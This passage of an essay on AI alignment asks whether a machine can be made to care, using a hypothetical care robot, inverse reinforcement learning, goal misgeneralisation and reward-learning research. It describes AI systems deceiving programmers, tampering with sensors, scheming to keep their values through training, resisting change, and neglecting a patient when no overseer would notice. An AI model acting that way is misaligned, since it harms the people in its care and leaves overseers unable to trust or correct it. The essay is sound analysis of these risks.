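The fourth machine leaves the switch alone, just as the relief-seeker does, although it gives silence more than twice as much weight as relief. When the weights add up to 1, the switch scores 0.9 − w₁, so any machine with a weight above 0.2 on relief will leave it alone. Passing this test shows that a machine gives relief some weight, but not that it gives relief the most weight.

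The silence-seeker and the approval-seeker both use the switch, but their scores for soothing differ when the recorder is broken. The approval-seeker's score falls to −0.3, while the silence-seeker's stays at 0.7.

An observer can measure the weight on relief, w₁, by watching the machine on nights when the woman suffers in silence and nobody knows. On those nights relief is all that soothing her brings, so soothing scores w₁ minus the cost. If the machine goes to her when the cost is 0.25 but stays away when it is 0.35, w₁ lies between those numbers. Batson's group did something similar when they made Elaine's shocks more severe.

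This procedure works only if the three quantities are the right ones. If a monitor by the bed showed a low pain reading whenever the woman felt better, "relief" in the training data could mean either her relief or the low reading. The observer would then need another situation, such as one with a faulty monitor, to tell which the machine cared about.

### How far more data can narrow the field

Some ambiguity about goals turns out to be harmless. The standard example is reward shaping, which replaces a reward function R with

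R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state.

Take a relief-seeking machine with γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 when the room is quiet and 0 when the woman is crying. When she stops crying, the added terms raise the machine's reward by 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, which looks like a strong preference for silence. But each later step of quiet lowers the reward by 1, because 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If the quiet lasts, these discounted losses add up to 9 and cancel the initial gain. Whatever the machine does, the discounted sum of the added terms is −Φ of its starting state, so they can't make one plan better than another. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind preserves the best policies in every environment. An engineer who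 found the shaped reward R′ written inside the machine might wrongly conclude that it craved silence, and so mispredict its behavior.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculated how much of the reward function a policy leaves undetermined when an agent chooses partly at random but favours better actions. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. If the machine with 1,024 situations had three possible actions, its reward function would have 3,072 numbers and its policy would supply 2,048, leaving 1,024 free. An observer could choose any number for how well the agent expects to do from each state onward, and find a reward function that fits both those numbers and the policy. This is possible because a choice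 reflects both what an agent gets now and what it expects later, and the policy doesn't separate the two.

A second agent can help to separate them. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or act in sufficiently different environments, their policies together identify the reward function up to an added constant. For this to work, the observer must know both policies exactly and how each environment works, and the agents must share a goal and choose in the way the model assumes. The policies would also not help with the microphone switch if neither agent had ever had one.

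Economists study the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that under matching assumptions their model is equivalent to the one used in inverse reinforcement learning. The economists' agent always takes the option it likes best at the moment, but its tastes fluctuate in ways nobody else can see, while the computer scientists' agent has steady tastes and randomises its choices. The two agents' recorded choices are statistically indistinguishable. One way to determine the reward function is to fix the reward of one action in advance, which economists call an anchor-action assumption. The care example does this by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. This makes the arithmetic possible, but the zeros were not inferred from the machine's behaviour.

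In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even in unlimited amounts. One kind is the comparison of two pieces of behaviour, which developers use to train chatbots. A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does, because how often she errs depends on how close the two options are in value. Under a common formula, she chooses an option that is better by one unit of reward about 73% of the time, and one that is better by two units about 88% of the time. If the formula holds exactly and she compares every possible fragment of behaviour, her choices determine her whole reward function, except for events that can't happen. But a developer could in principle learn exactly what the judge wants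 and still not know what a machine trained on her choices would come to want.

Skalse and colleagues also ask when the remaining ambiguity matters. A developer who only wants the best behaviour in the environment that supplied the data can usually tolerate it, because the reward functions that fit the data mostly lead to the same behaviour there. In a new environment, they may lead to different behaviour. Suppose soothing a patient leads to sleep half the time and calm wakefulness the other half. One reward function gives 1 to each outcome, and another gives 11 to sleep and −9 to wakefulness. Both give soothing an average reward of 1, so both lead to the same behaviour. With a new patient who never falls asleep, soothing is worth 1 under the first function and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the old behaviour perfectly and still give an action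 any value wherever the new environment works differently. The proof depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, and they note that the result would be weaker for simpler reward functions.

An observer who knows an agent's goal can still fail to predict its behaviour, because the behaviour also depends on the agent's beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A succeeds in 60% of patients and treatment B in 40%, and the AI has learned exactly how each treatment's results are associated with blood pressure. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that artificially improves their blood pressure. Two causal models fit all the training data. In one, A would succeed in 80% of the new patients and B in 20%, while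 in the other, A would succeed in 40% and B in 80%. The AI will choose the treatment that its model predicts will succeed more often, but observers can't tell from its past behaviour which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when past behaviour rules out a future choice. Roughly, a choice is easier to rule out if the new circumstances were common in training. They also prove that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be. So two care machines could share the goal of ending the woman's pain and have identical records, yet treat her differently when she starts a new drug.

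### A mapping for every possible history

A defender of input-output specifications could answer that these mappings were too short, and that the developer should specify the right action for every possible history, including those in which someone installs a switch, the recorder breaks or the woman hides her pain. Any machine that satisfied this specification would go to her in all of these cases.

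This may well be enough for her safety. She would get her painkiller on the silent night too, even if the machine were a giant lookup table or a perfect actor and philosophers still doubted its compassion.

But nobody can write such a specification. Block considers a version of this objection to his own machine, which starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block can accept this because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so his machine only has to be logically possible. He suggests ways to save space, such as storing the conversations as a branching tree or limiting them to the 850 words of Basic English, but admits that these only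 postpone the combinatorial explosion.

The care machine's ten yes-or-no facts, recorded once a minute, allow 2⁶⁰⁰ different histories in an hour, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. A developer can't list the right action for each history in a table, or test a finished machine on all of them. She has to build something far shorter than the table, such as a program or a trained network, that computes an action for histories she never considered.

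In nearly every history, then, the developer's list has no entry, and the machine does whatever its inner process produces.

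## Stating compassion as a rule, a label or an instruction

A developer who can't write down the right action for every history can instead try to name what she wants and let the machine work out the rest. She might give it a rule against causing harm, a detector that labels people as happy or unhappy, or an instruction to love people. Each is much shorter than a list of actions for every history, but depends on something inside the machine to supply what she left out.

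The earliest approach, at least in fiction, was to write rules. In 1942 Isaac Asimov drew up laws for robots, the first of which forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) argued that laws like these are bound to be ambiguous and that applying them takes judgement. He worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

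### Hard-wired happiness

Hibbard wanted to give machines emotions instead of laws. By emotions he meant the basic values that guide learning, as when food encourages an animal to repeat what it has just done and pain discourages it. A machine that loved people, meaning that it wanted them to be happy and to prosper, could learn how to behave in situations that no law covers. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that people's happiness reinforced the machines' behaviour and people's unhappiness discouraged it.

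He foresaw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he took as his model a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own. He thought they shouldn't even want our company, in case we preferred to be alone, though they might value our wanting their company.

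This is closer to compassion than a list of actions is, because it starts from how people are doing. But the engineers would hard-wire a classifier, a program that sorts images and sounds into categories. A care machine built this way would respond to the woman's face and voice. If she hid her pain well one night, it would detect nothing wrong, unless another of Hibbard's suggested measures, such as a prediction of her health, picked up the problem.

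### What the labels leave open

In a draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligent machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called the scenario contradictory, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered on a mailing list that the problem affected supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in general, and that Hibbard could always appeal to some unspecified algorithm that didn't have it. Hibbard's *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) replied that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

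Yudkowsky set out the general problem in *Magical Categories* (2008). His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Telling two pictures apart is easy, since a machine only has to compare them dot by dot. Deciding whether a new picture counts as a smile is a different task, and nothing in the picture itself settles the answer.
2. Any practical set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of concepts. A black-and-white image 256 dots square has 65,536 dots, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to *that* power.
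3. Which of these concepts the machine picks therefore depends on how it generalises. Suppose its examples are three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. If it later meets a molecular smiley face, it can put it with the smiles or with the boat, and either choice fits the examples perfectly.
4. People sort new cases using values that the examples never called upon. Hibbard finds it obvious that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile because he knows he doesn't want a galaxy full of them. Someone sorting paintings would happily say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint.
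5. So the machine can agree with its makers on every training example and disagree with them later, when it meets cases that nobody had thought about.

The second step is the care machine's problem of the 24 missing situations on a far larger scale. The fourth adds an explanation of why the missing entries can be hard to fill in even for someone who understands the old ones. In Yudkowsky's example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off life support is killing, because life support didn't exist then and the people labelling the pictures would never have had to consider it.

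He illustrates the conclusion with a story he had heard in several versions and never traced to a source. Army researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. When they tested it on 100 more, the network classified every one correctly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

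The fact that many concepts fit a set of examples doesn't show that a machine will learn a bad one. Children also learn from a few examples that fit countless concepts, and they mostly learn the ones their parents have. Hibbard was right that machines could learn to tell a drawing of a face from a face. But a machine that acts to make its classifier report happiness can create new cases, and it has a reason to create those the classifier wrongly labels as happiness.

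Yudkowsky also argued that a perfect concept of a smile wouldn't be enough. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can get more by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. One reader commented that such a machine might behave well early on mainly to deceive its programmers, because the few smiles it could get by pleasing them would be trivial compared with the number it could expect later. In 2004 Hibbard had modified the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes.

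In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded a version of this second argument. He wrote that his error was failing to see that the AI would increase its reinforcement by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about tiny smiling faces, which he now considered moot. He gave up the proposal but still thought a machine could learn to recognise happiness. The fault he conceded resembles the case of the microphone switch, except that the machine tampers with the woman instead of the microphone.

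### Levers without machinery

Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) criticizes an alternative to labels, the hope that a machine could acquire compassion as children do, from being treated kindly. The name comes from a television show that someone described to him, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries a lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too.

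Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers made the captain's mistake when they wrote statements such as "apple is-a fruit" into a program and expected it to know about apples. The word "apple" is a lever that works on a person because it activates machinery in the brain, including a great deal of stored knowledge about how apples look from different angles, how they taste and how to hold one. The mistake is easy to make because people can't see this machinery, and because they tend to notice what changes and the machinery is always there. A variable named "compassion" in the care machine's program would also be a lever without the machinery it needs to work.

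Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to upbringing. An animal that grows a fur coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows a coat, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. An onlooker who sees only the cold and then the coat may conclude that the cold alone produced the coat. Similarly, children who grow up hearing a jumble of pseudo-languages turn it into a language with proper grammar, so they must be doing more than copying. Returning kindness for kindness probably also depends on inherited machinery, and a fish raised by loving parents would not learn to do it. Yudkowsky concludes that a developer who can't program plain niceness certainly can't program niceness that appears only in response to a good childhood.

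When Yudkowsky published the essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether they could at least agree that the state of a grown AI would depend on the environment in which it was raised. Yudkowsky agreed, but preferred to say that it would depend on how the programmers had made the young AI depend on its environment. Hanson also objected that Yudkowsky was slandering a generation of researchers, who gave their data structures suggestive names without thinking that a name carried all our knowledge of fruit. Yudkowsky replied that many of them, including leaders of the field, had made that mistake.

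The claim that a conditional response needs extra machinery is most convincing when engineers write each response separately. A general method can be simpler than one with exceptions. For example, a program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. Similarly, a system that learns well in general might pick up many human responses without code specific to any of them. In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether programmers were really going to write, line by line, the code that would make an AI resent its low status. A pretrained language model can write in the voice of a resentful teenager or a tender nurse without such code, because it has learned from text how such people respond.

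Training on human writing has therefore copied more than the levers, since something in the network produces appropriate responses to new situations. But a network can produce a nurse's response without being moved as she is. Hanson's question is now also practical, because developers choose much of the text used early in a model's training, including constitutions that explain how it should behave. Other researchers would rather build the missing machinery, by making the agent's own reward depend on another's suffering.

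### Would an intelligent machine misread its orders?

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Richard Loosemore, 2014) gives a fuller defence of Hibbard's complaint that the smiley-face machine is brilliant and stupid at once. The nanny is a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore imagines its programmers objecting by reminding it that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error might make it act against their intentions, and that the drip is a perfect example. He argues that the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care."

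Loosemore thinks no superintelligent machine could coherently give that answer. It would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be mistaken, and that it lacks the time to finish its searches. It could insist on the drip only by treating its conclusions as beyond question, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, while knowing that they aren't.

Programmers could also add code that makes the machine check its interpretation of happiness with them before acting. Yudkowsky thought the machine might satisfy this check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore finds that odd, because rewiring their brains before asking them would violate the instruction to ask first.

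He says the scenarios depend on the assumption that the machine reasons with explicit logical statements and maximises a number. In the design he prefers, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The machine's motives would then be spread through the whole system and take in a lot of context, so the failure of a single line of code would not ruin everything. He points out that about seven billion people already have general intelligence of this kind, while nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind.

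Loosemore's account of how AI would be designed has proved more accurate than the scenarios he attacked. Large language models are networks of many interacting elements, and nobody writes their goals down as a formula. His argument about fallibility is weaker, because it treats a goal like a belief. A machine that knows it makes mistakes has good reason to check whether the drip will produce pleasure, but no reason to reconsider wanting pleasure unless it already wants to do what its programmers intended. Otherwise, they can convince it that it has misunderstood them without giving it any motive to act differently.

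If the programmers have made the AI care about their intentions, Loosemore is right that it will listen to them, and a gross misreading becomes unlikely. But intelligence alone doesn't provide that motive, as we can see from the psychopaths among the seven billion people he counts.

### Telling a machine to love

The philosopher Michael Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, proposes giving an AI a goal that it will understand better as it improves. Developers would instruct an AI of roughly human ability to love humanity. As it became more intelligent, it would learn more about what love involves, partly by studying loving relationships between people, and would apply what it learned to its relationship with us.

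Prinzing hopes this will avoid what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, which means following the letter of an instruction while violating its spirit. A machine told to maximise happiness might put electrodes in people's brains and leave them in a stupor. Prinzing thinks the meaning of the word "love" rules this out. He cites research in which people found it very contradictory to say that two people loved each other if one of them was not invested in the other's well-being "for his or her own sake". He has in mind both the affection between close friends or family members and compassionate love, which arises when someone else seems to be in distress or need.

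An instruction of this kind has an advantage over a list of results because it specifies the motive. If the care machine loved the woman in this sense, it couldn't be seeking only quiet or approval. Love also has limits that "promote human well-being" lacks. Someone who killed a healthy man and used his organs to save five others could hardly claim to have loved him. A machine that loved everyone equally wouldn't harm one person to please another. Prinzing compares it to someone whose two friends are fighting. That person won't help either friend ruin the other and may have to withdraw from both.

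Prinzing also compares his proposal with two others. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Prinzing objects that the AI would have to simulate improved versions of billions of people, with no examples to learn from, and might find that these versions agreed on little beyond basic needs. Bostrom described an AI that works out what is morally right and does it. Prinzing prefers love because people disagree much more about what morality is than about what love is.

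He assumes that a machine could acquire a concept such as love, and explicitly sets aside the question of how. This was a large assumption, though today's language models have made it look much more reasonable. The harder step is to "give" the AI love as its final goal. Telling a person to love her neighbours may have some effect, because she has the capacity to love and the words can draw on it. The instruction would have no effect on an AI that lacks this capacity.

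Loving someone also differs from having the goal of being loving. An AI that studied what love requires and then did it would attend to the woman's pain because love requires attention to pain. It would be more like the dutiful nurse than the compassionate one. The woman would probably still be well cared for, provided the AI really had adopted the goal.

### Understanding a value and holding it

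Someone who understands a value can work out what it favours, but they hold the value only if they want those things for their own sake. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), illustrates the difference with contraception. In a manner of speaking, natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction. People who understand this feel no pressure to want what natural selection "wanted", and they don't start to find contraceptives abhorrent.

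The care machine could be in the same position. A machine that wants quiet can know that its developer wanted it to relieve the woman's pain and would be horrified by the microphone switch. This knowledge helps it predict what the developer will do, and it might use that to hide the switch from her. Rob Bensinger of MIRI summed this up as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett notes that the genie in Bensinger's essay cares a great deal about the goal its makers wrote into it, but not about what they meant.

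Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explains why it is hard to write down what we mean. A man in a wheelchair has a device that can bring about any outcome he can specify, and his mother is trapped in a burning building. He asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each prohibition he adds excludes one more bad outcome, so the wish gradually becomes a lookup table of his judgements about everything that could happen. He cares about her life, her health and her state of mind, and about how saving her affects other people. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe.

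Yudkowsky had earlier been more hopeful about relying on an AI's understanding. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined a friendly AI by how it behaves towards people, and said that the term did not imply copying the human instincts for friendship. He noted that people judge friendliness with a great deal of inner complexity, and that if an AI fully understood this, "there may be no need for design compromises". He still devoted much of the book to designing the AI's goals.

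### What language models changed

A current language model can explain what compassion is, distinguish it from pity, and suggest what to say to a frightened patient. It can also explain why people who ask to be made happy don't want a dopamine drip. Few people now doubt that machines can understand compassion in this sense, so the dispute has moved from what compassion means to whether a machine acts on it for its own sake.

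Barnett's essay was an early attempt to work out what this meant for the older arguments. He agrees that MIRI's researchers never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble understanding human values, and that they always thought it would be hard to make one care. But he argues that they also expected trouble with a task in between, obtaining a function that gives people an open and reliable measure of how good any outcome is. An AI's understanding of human values wouldn't be enough to provide one, because the AI might lie or say nothing.

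As evidence, Barnett quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods the room a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Unlike the broom, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people meant, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He therefore thought MIRI should consider it easier than before to make AI do what people want, though he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

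The developer of the care machine no longer has to rely on a few labelled smiles to convey what she wants. She can describe the silent night or the microphone switch to a model and ask what a compassionate carer would do, and it will usually give a sensible answer. This largely answers the argument about labels in *Magical Categories*, but not the one about permanent smiles, because a machine built to get the model's approval may get it in ways that don't help the woman.

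Those who shared MIRI's view replied that Barnett had misunderstood, since the hard part had always been making the AI care. Barnett had anticipated this reply in his essay, citing a similar remark by Soares. Bensinger had admitted, however, that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had even praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny would be "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". In May 2024 he added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, saying that people were misrepresenting it. He wrote that the essay was about how complex human values are, which matters for what an AI would have to *want*, not for what it could understand.

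A year after his essay, Barnett stood by its content but regretted its careless wording. He restated his main point as a claim about behaviour, saying that people around 2015 had pictured an AI that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme or take an instruction far too literally, and that language models generally do neither. One reviewer of the essay agreed that opinion had shifted. The reviewer recalled that people in 2007 thought it impossible to get even approximate human values out of an AI in a convenient form before it was dangerously powerful, and said that language models had disproved this by 2023. The same reviewer found Yudkowsky's preface implausible.

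Barnett's restatement is strong evidence against the literal-minded genie but weaker evidence about motives, because machines with any of several motives would respond helpfully to ordinary requests. However, the distinction between understanding and acting is less clear in a language model than in a genie, because a model writes by predicting text. If training has made it predict what a kind carer would say, it writes that, without a separate step between understanding and acting. But the same ability lets it predict what a cruel carer would say, so something else has to determine which it writes.

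Neither side has changed its position since. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book considers whether such training makes an AI more likely to care about what people care about, and answers, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It argues that human writing makes concepts such as kindness more prominent in an AI's thinking, but that an AI's behaviour comes from a tangle of internal forces, which is unlikely to produce exactly the right kind of caring. One of its examples is chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic users psychotic. In that case, at least, a system can describe good care but fail to give it.

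J.D. Pressman takes nearly the opposite view in *JDP Reviews IABIED*, writing that the problem of getting an AI to internalise human values and act on them, before it becomes too powerful to correct, "has basically been solved". *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which they couldn't do ten years ago. An AI could receive all of this information without sharing those preferences. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has a central figure in Yudkowsky but no standard argument for its critics to answer.

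Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He accepts that an AI can know what helpfulness or honesty means without being motivated by it. But today's AIs have to understand such concepts very early in their development, and he thinks this makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives. He answers comparisons with natural selection the same way. Evolution couldn't aim human motives directly at the spread of genes, but developers can train a model that already knows what kindness is. This is a reason to think training is more likely to produce compassion, though it doesn't establish how likely.

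Even a model that acquired the motive from human examples might lose it as it became more capable. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* points out that a language model growing into a superintelligence would have no example of a kind, humanlike superintelligence to follow. One reply is that people who increased their own intelligence would have no such example either, and would have to work out for themselves how to stay kind. If we would trust a compassionate person to manage this better than the model, that is presumably because we think she already cares about other people and would keep caring as she changed.

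## Rewarding compassionate behaviour

A developer can reward a model whenever it acts as a compassionate person would, instead of describing compassion to it. *RLVER* (2025) describes a direct attempt, in which a language model talks with a program that plays a user and updates an emotion score, from 0 to 100, after every reply. The model's reward is the final score divided by 100.

This comes closer to compassion than a list of approved phrases would, because the reward depends on how the user feels, or at least on a number that stands for it. But a model could earn the reward because it wants the user to feel better, because it wants a high number, or because it has learned which phrases raise the number. As with the care machine, the reward is the same for all three motives, so it leaves open which one training tends to produce.

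### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers gave their agents 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but the levels varied enough that an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

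Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward function correctly rewarded only getting coins, but "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent, and often ran straight past it.

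More varied training largely solved the problem. Misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. A developer could include nights when the woman suffers in silence, but the developer would have to think of that case first and score it correctly. Scoring it is harder than scoring a coin level, where the programmer always knows the coin's location, because an overseer may not know that a silent patient is in pain.

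Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to open chests, using one key for each. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. The agents had come to pursue keys for their own sake. The researchers expect this when the means is simpler than the real goal or comes up more often, as food comes up more often in a human life than descendants do. A care machine could come to value tidy beds or patients' gratitude in the same way.

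These agents were small networks that learned everything from the game, so they had no concept of a coin before training. A language model already has a concept of compassion when its reinforcement learning begins, so Carlsmith thinks such concepts are more likely to shape its motives.

### Motives that bring about their own reinforcement

In 2025 the researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a general account of which motives survive training. It treats an AI as a collection of patterns of computation, including motives, each of which influences what the AI does in some situations. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that contributed to high-scoring actions. A motive gains influence to the extent that the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it.

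To predict how well a motive will do, we work out how an AI with that motive would act, trace the consequences as far as the reward, and ask whether the motive ends up with more influence over the AI that developers finally release. A motive is maximally fit if no other would gain more influence. Mallen describes three main families of such motives:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to their own selection, such as being the model that developers release.
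- Schemers want something that they can get only by having influence after training. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible in the long run would try to score well now so that it can make paper clips later.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, each of which earns reward in some situations, and which together produce high-scoring behaviour everywhere.

Compassion could be one part of a kludge of motives. When the machine comforts the woman and she feels better, the overseer notices and rewards it. Wanting her to feel better therefore earns reward, perhaps alongside a liking for polite phrases and neat records. If the reward tracked her relief exactly, compassion would be as fit as any other motive for this work. But if the overseer sometimes scores a cheerful report of a bad night higher than an honest one, a purely compassionate machine earns less than a machine with a different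 motive could. Mallen thinks this is usually the case, because rewards are rarely accurate enough to make the intended motive the fittest.

Compassion could also make an AI a schemer. An AI that cared about the patients it would meet after training would have a reason to score well now so that it could go on to help them, and it might resist attempts to change what it cares about. Mallen mentions Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that, in some experiments, has schemed on behalf of animal welfare. So an AI could want suffering to end for the sufferers' sake and still be dishonest with its developers.

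The motive a model ends up with depends on how likely each motive is to arise, as well as on its fitness. Mallen compares this loosely to Bayesian inference, in which the final probability depends on both the starting probability and the evidence. Pretraining on human writing may make kindness more likely to arise. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since each has a single goal that applies everywhere. Whenever a model with a kludge of narrow motives is given a new kind of task, can predict what would score well and has no motive that fits, training pushes it a little towards wanting reward as such. This pressure is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

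Mallen's follow-up from Redwood Research, *Fitness-Seekers*, gives a reason to expect fewer schemers. A schemer has to keep in mind that it wants reward only to reach a later goal. If nothing in training depends on that thought, it may disappear and leave an AI that simply wants reward. The same could presumably happen to a machine that sought good reviews only so it could keep helping patients.

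### Punishing harm and punishing detected harm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it comes to learn the way the human brain does, makes a more pessimistic argument, which he published in 2025 and revised into 2026. It is about what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world, never on its thoughts. Examples include the score in a video game and the output of a model that rates a chatbot's replies. His argument has five steps when applied to the care machine.

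1. The machine loses points when the overseer finds that it has neglected the woman, and loses nothing for neglect that the overseer misses.
2. A penalty for neglect and a penalty for *detected* neglect therefore look exactly alike to the machine.
3. The overseer can't catch everything, especially in borderline cases. The machine learns the rule only by sometimes breaking it, so it will sometimes neglect her and lose nothing.
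4. Training therefore reinforces "don't neglect her" inconsistently and "don't get caught neglecting her" consistently. Over time the machine comes to be motivated by not getting caught.
5. If the machine can plan, it applies this motive to opportunities that it has never had before, including much more serious ones. It would take them if it were sure that nobody would find out.

A numerical example illustrates the fourth step. Suppose that training deducts 0.3 points for every visit, to discourage needless ones, and 1 point for every night of neglect that the overseer discovers. The woman is in pain on 100 nights, and the overseer would discover neglect on 95 of them. A machine that always goes to her scores −30, and one that never goes scores −95. A machine that goes only on the 95 nights when the overseer would discover neglect scores −28.5, the best of the three. If the overseer improves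 enough to discover neglect on 99 nights, always going still scores −30 and the selective machine scores −29.7. The selective machine's advantage shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, but it disappears only if the overseer would discover neglect on all 100 nights.

But the selective machine has to tell one kind of night from the other, and its advantage may be too small for training to ever pick up. Byrnes admits that this part of his case isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning often fails to find the highest-scoring strategy.

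Developers could stage opportunities to misbehave and penalise a machine that takes them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the machine wants. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes learns only which attempts fail. He still wants to get out, and would leave if he found the gate open and the guards gone. The comparison works best for a machine that already wants to do something forbidden, as the prisoner did before anyone punished him. A care machine needn't start out wanting to neglect its patient.

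### Simplicity, better judges and well-behaved chatbots

"Look after her" is a simpler rule than "look after her unless nobody will find out", and learning systems tend to learn simple rules. Byrnes replies that simplicity can decide between rules when there is no evidence either way, but this machine has evidence, because it has broken the rule and gained by it. Game-playing systems already learn rules with exceptions, such as that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. But blue ghosts are easy to see and appear regularly, and a machine would have much less opportunity to learn an exception for the rare nights when its overseer is mistaken.

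Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reinforcement learning in which the reward function gets smarter along with the agent. Byrnes answered that AI judges would still make mistakes and might themselves scheme. One reader objected that the judges only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. People could also start with a trustworthy human judge and use each trusted assistant to help supervise the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid reply to what he had written and revised the passage, but he doubts the plan for other reasons.

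Byrnes still maintains that good judges would control what an AI does without changing what it wants. A small child who loves climbing would also love to go into space. His parents can easily stop him from going, but they would find it much harder to stop him from wanting to. If Byrnes is right, the AI would care for the woman well while the judges were watching, but its reasons would have little to do with her.

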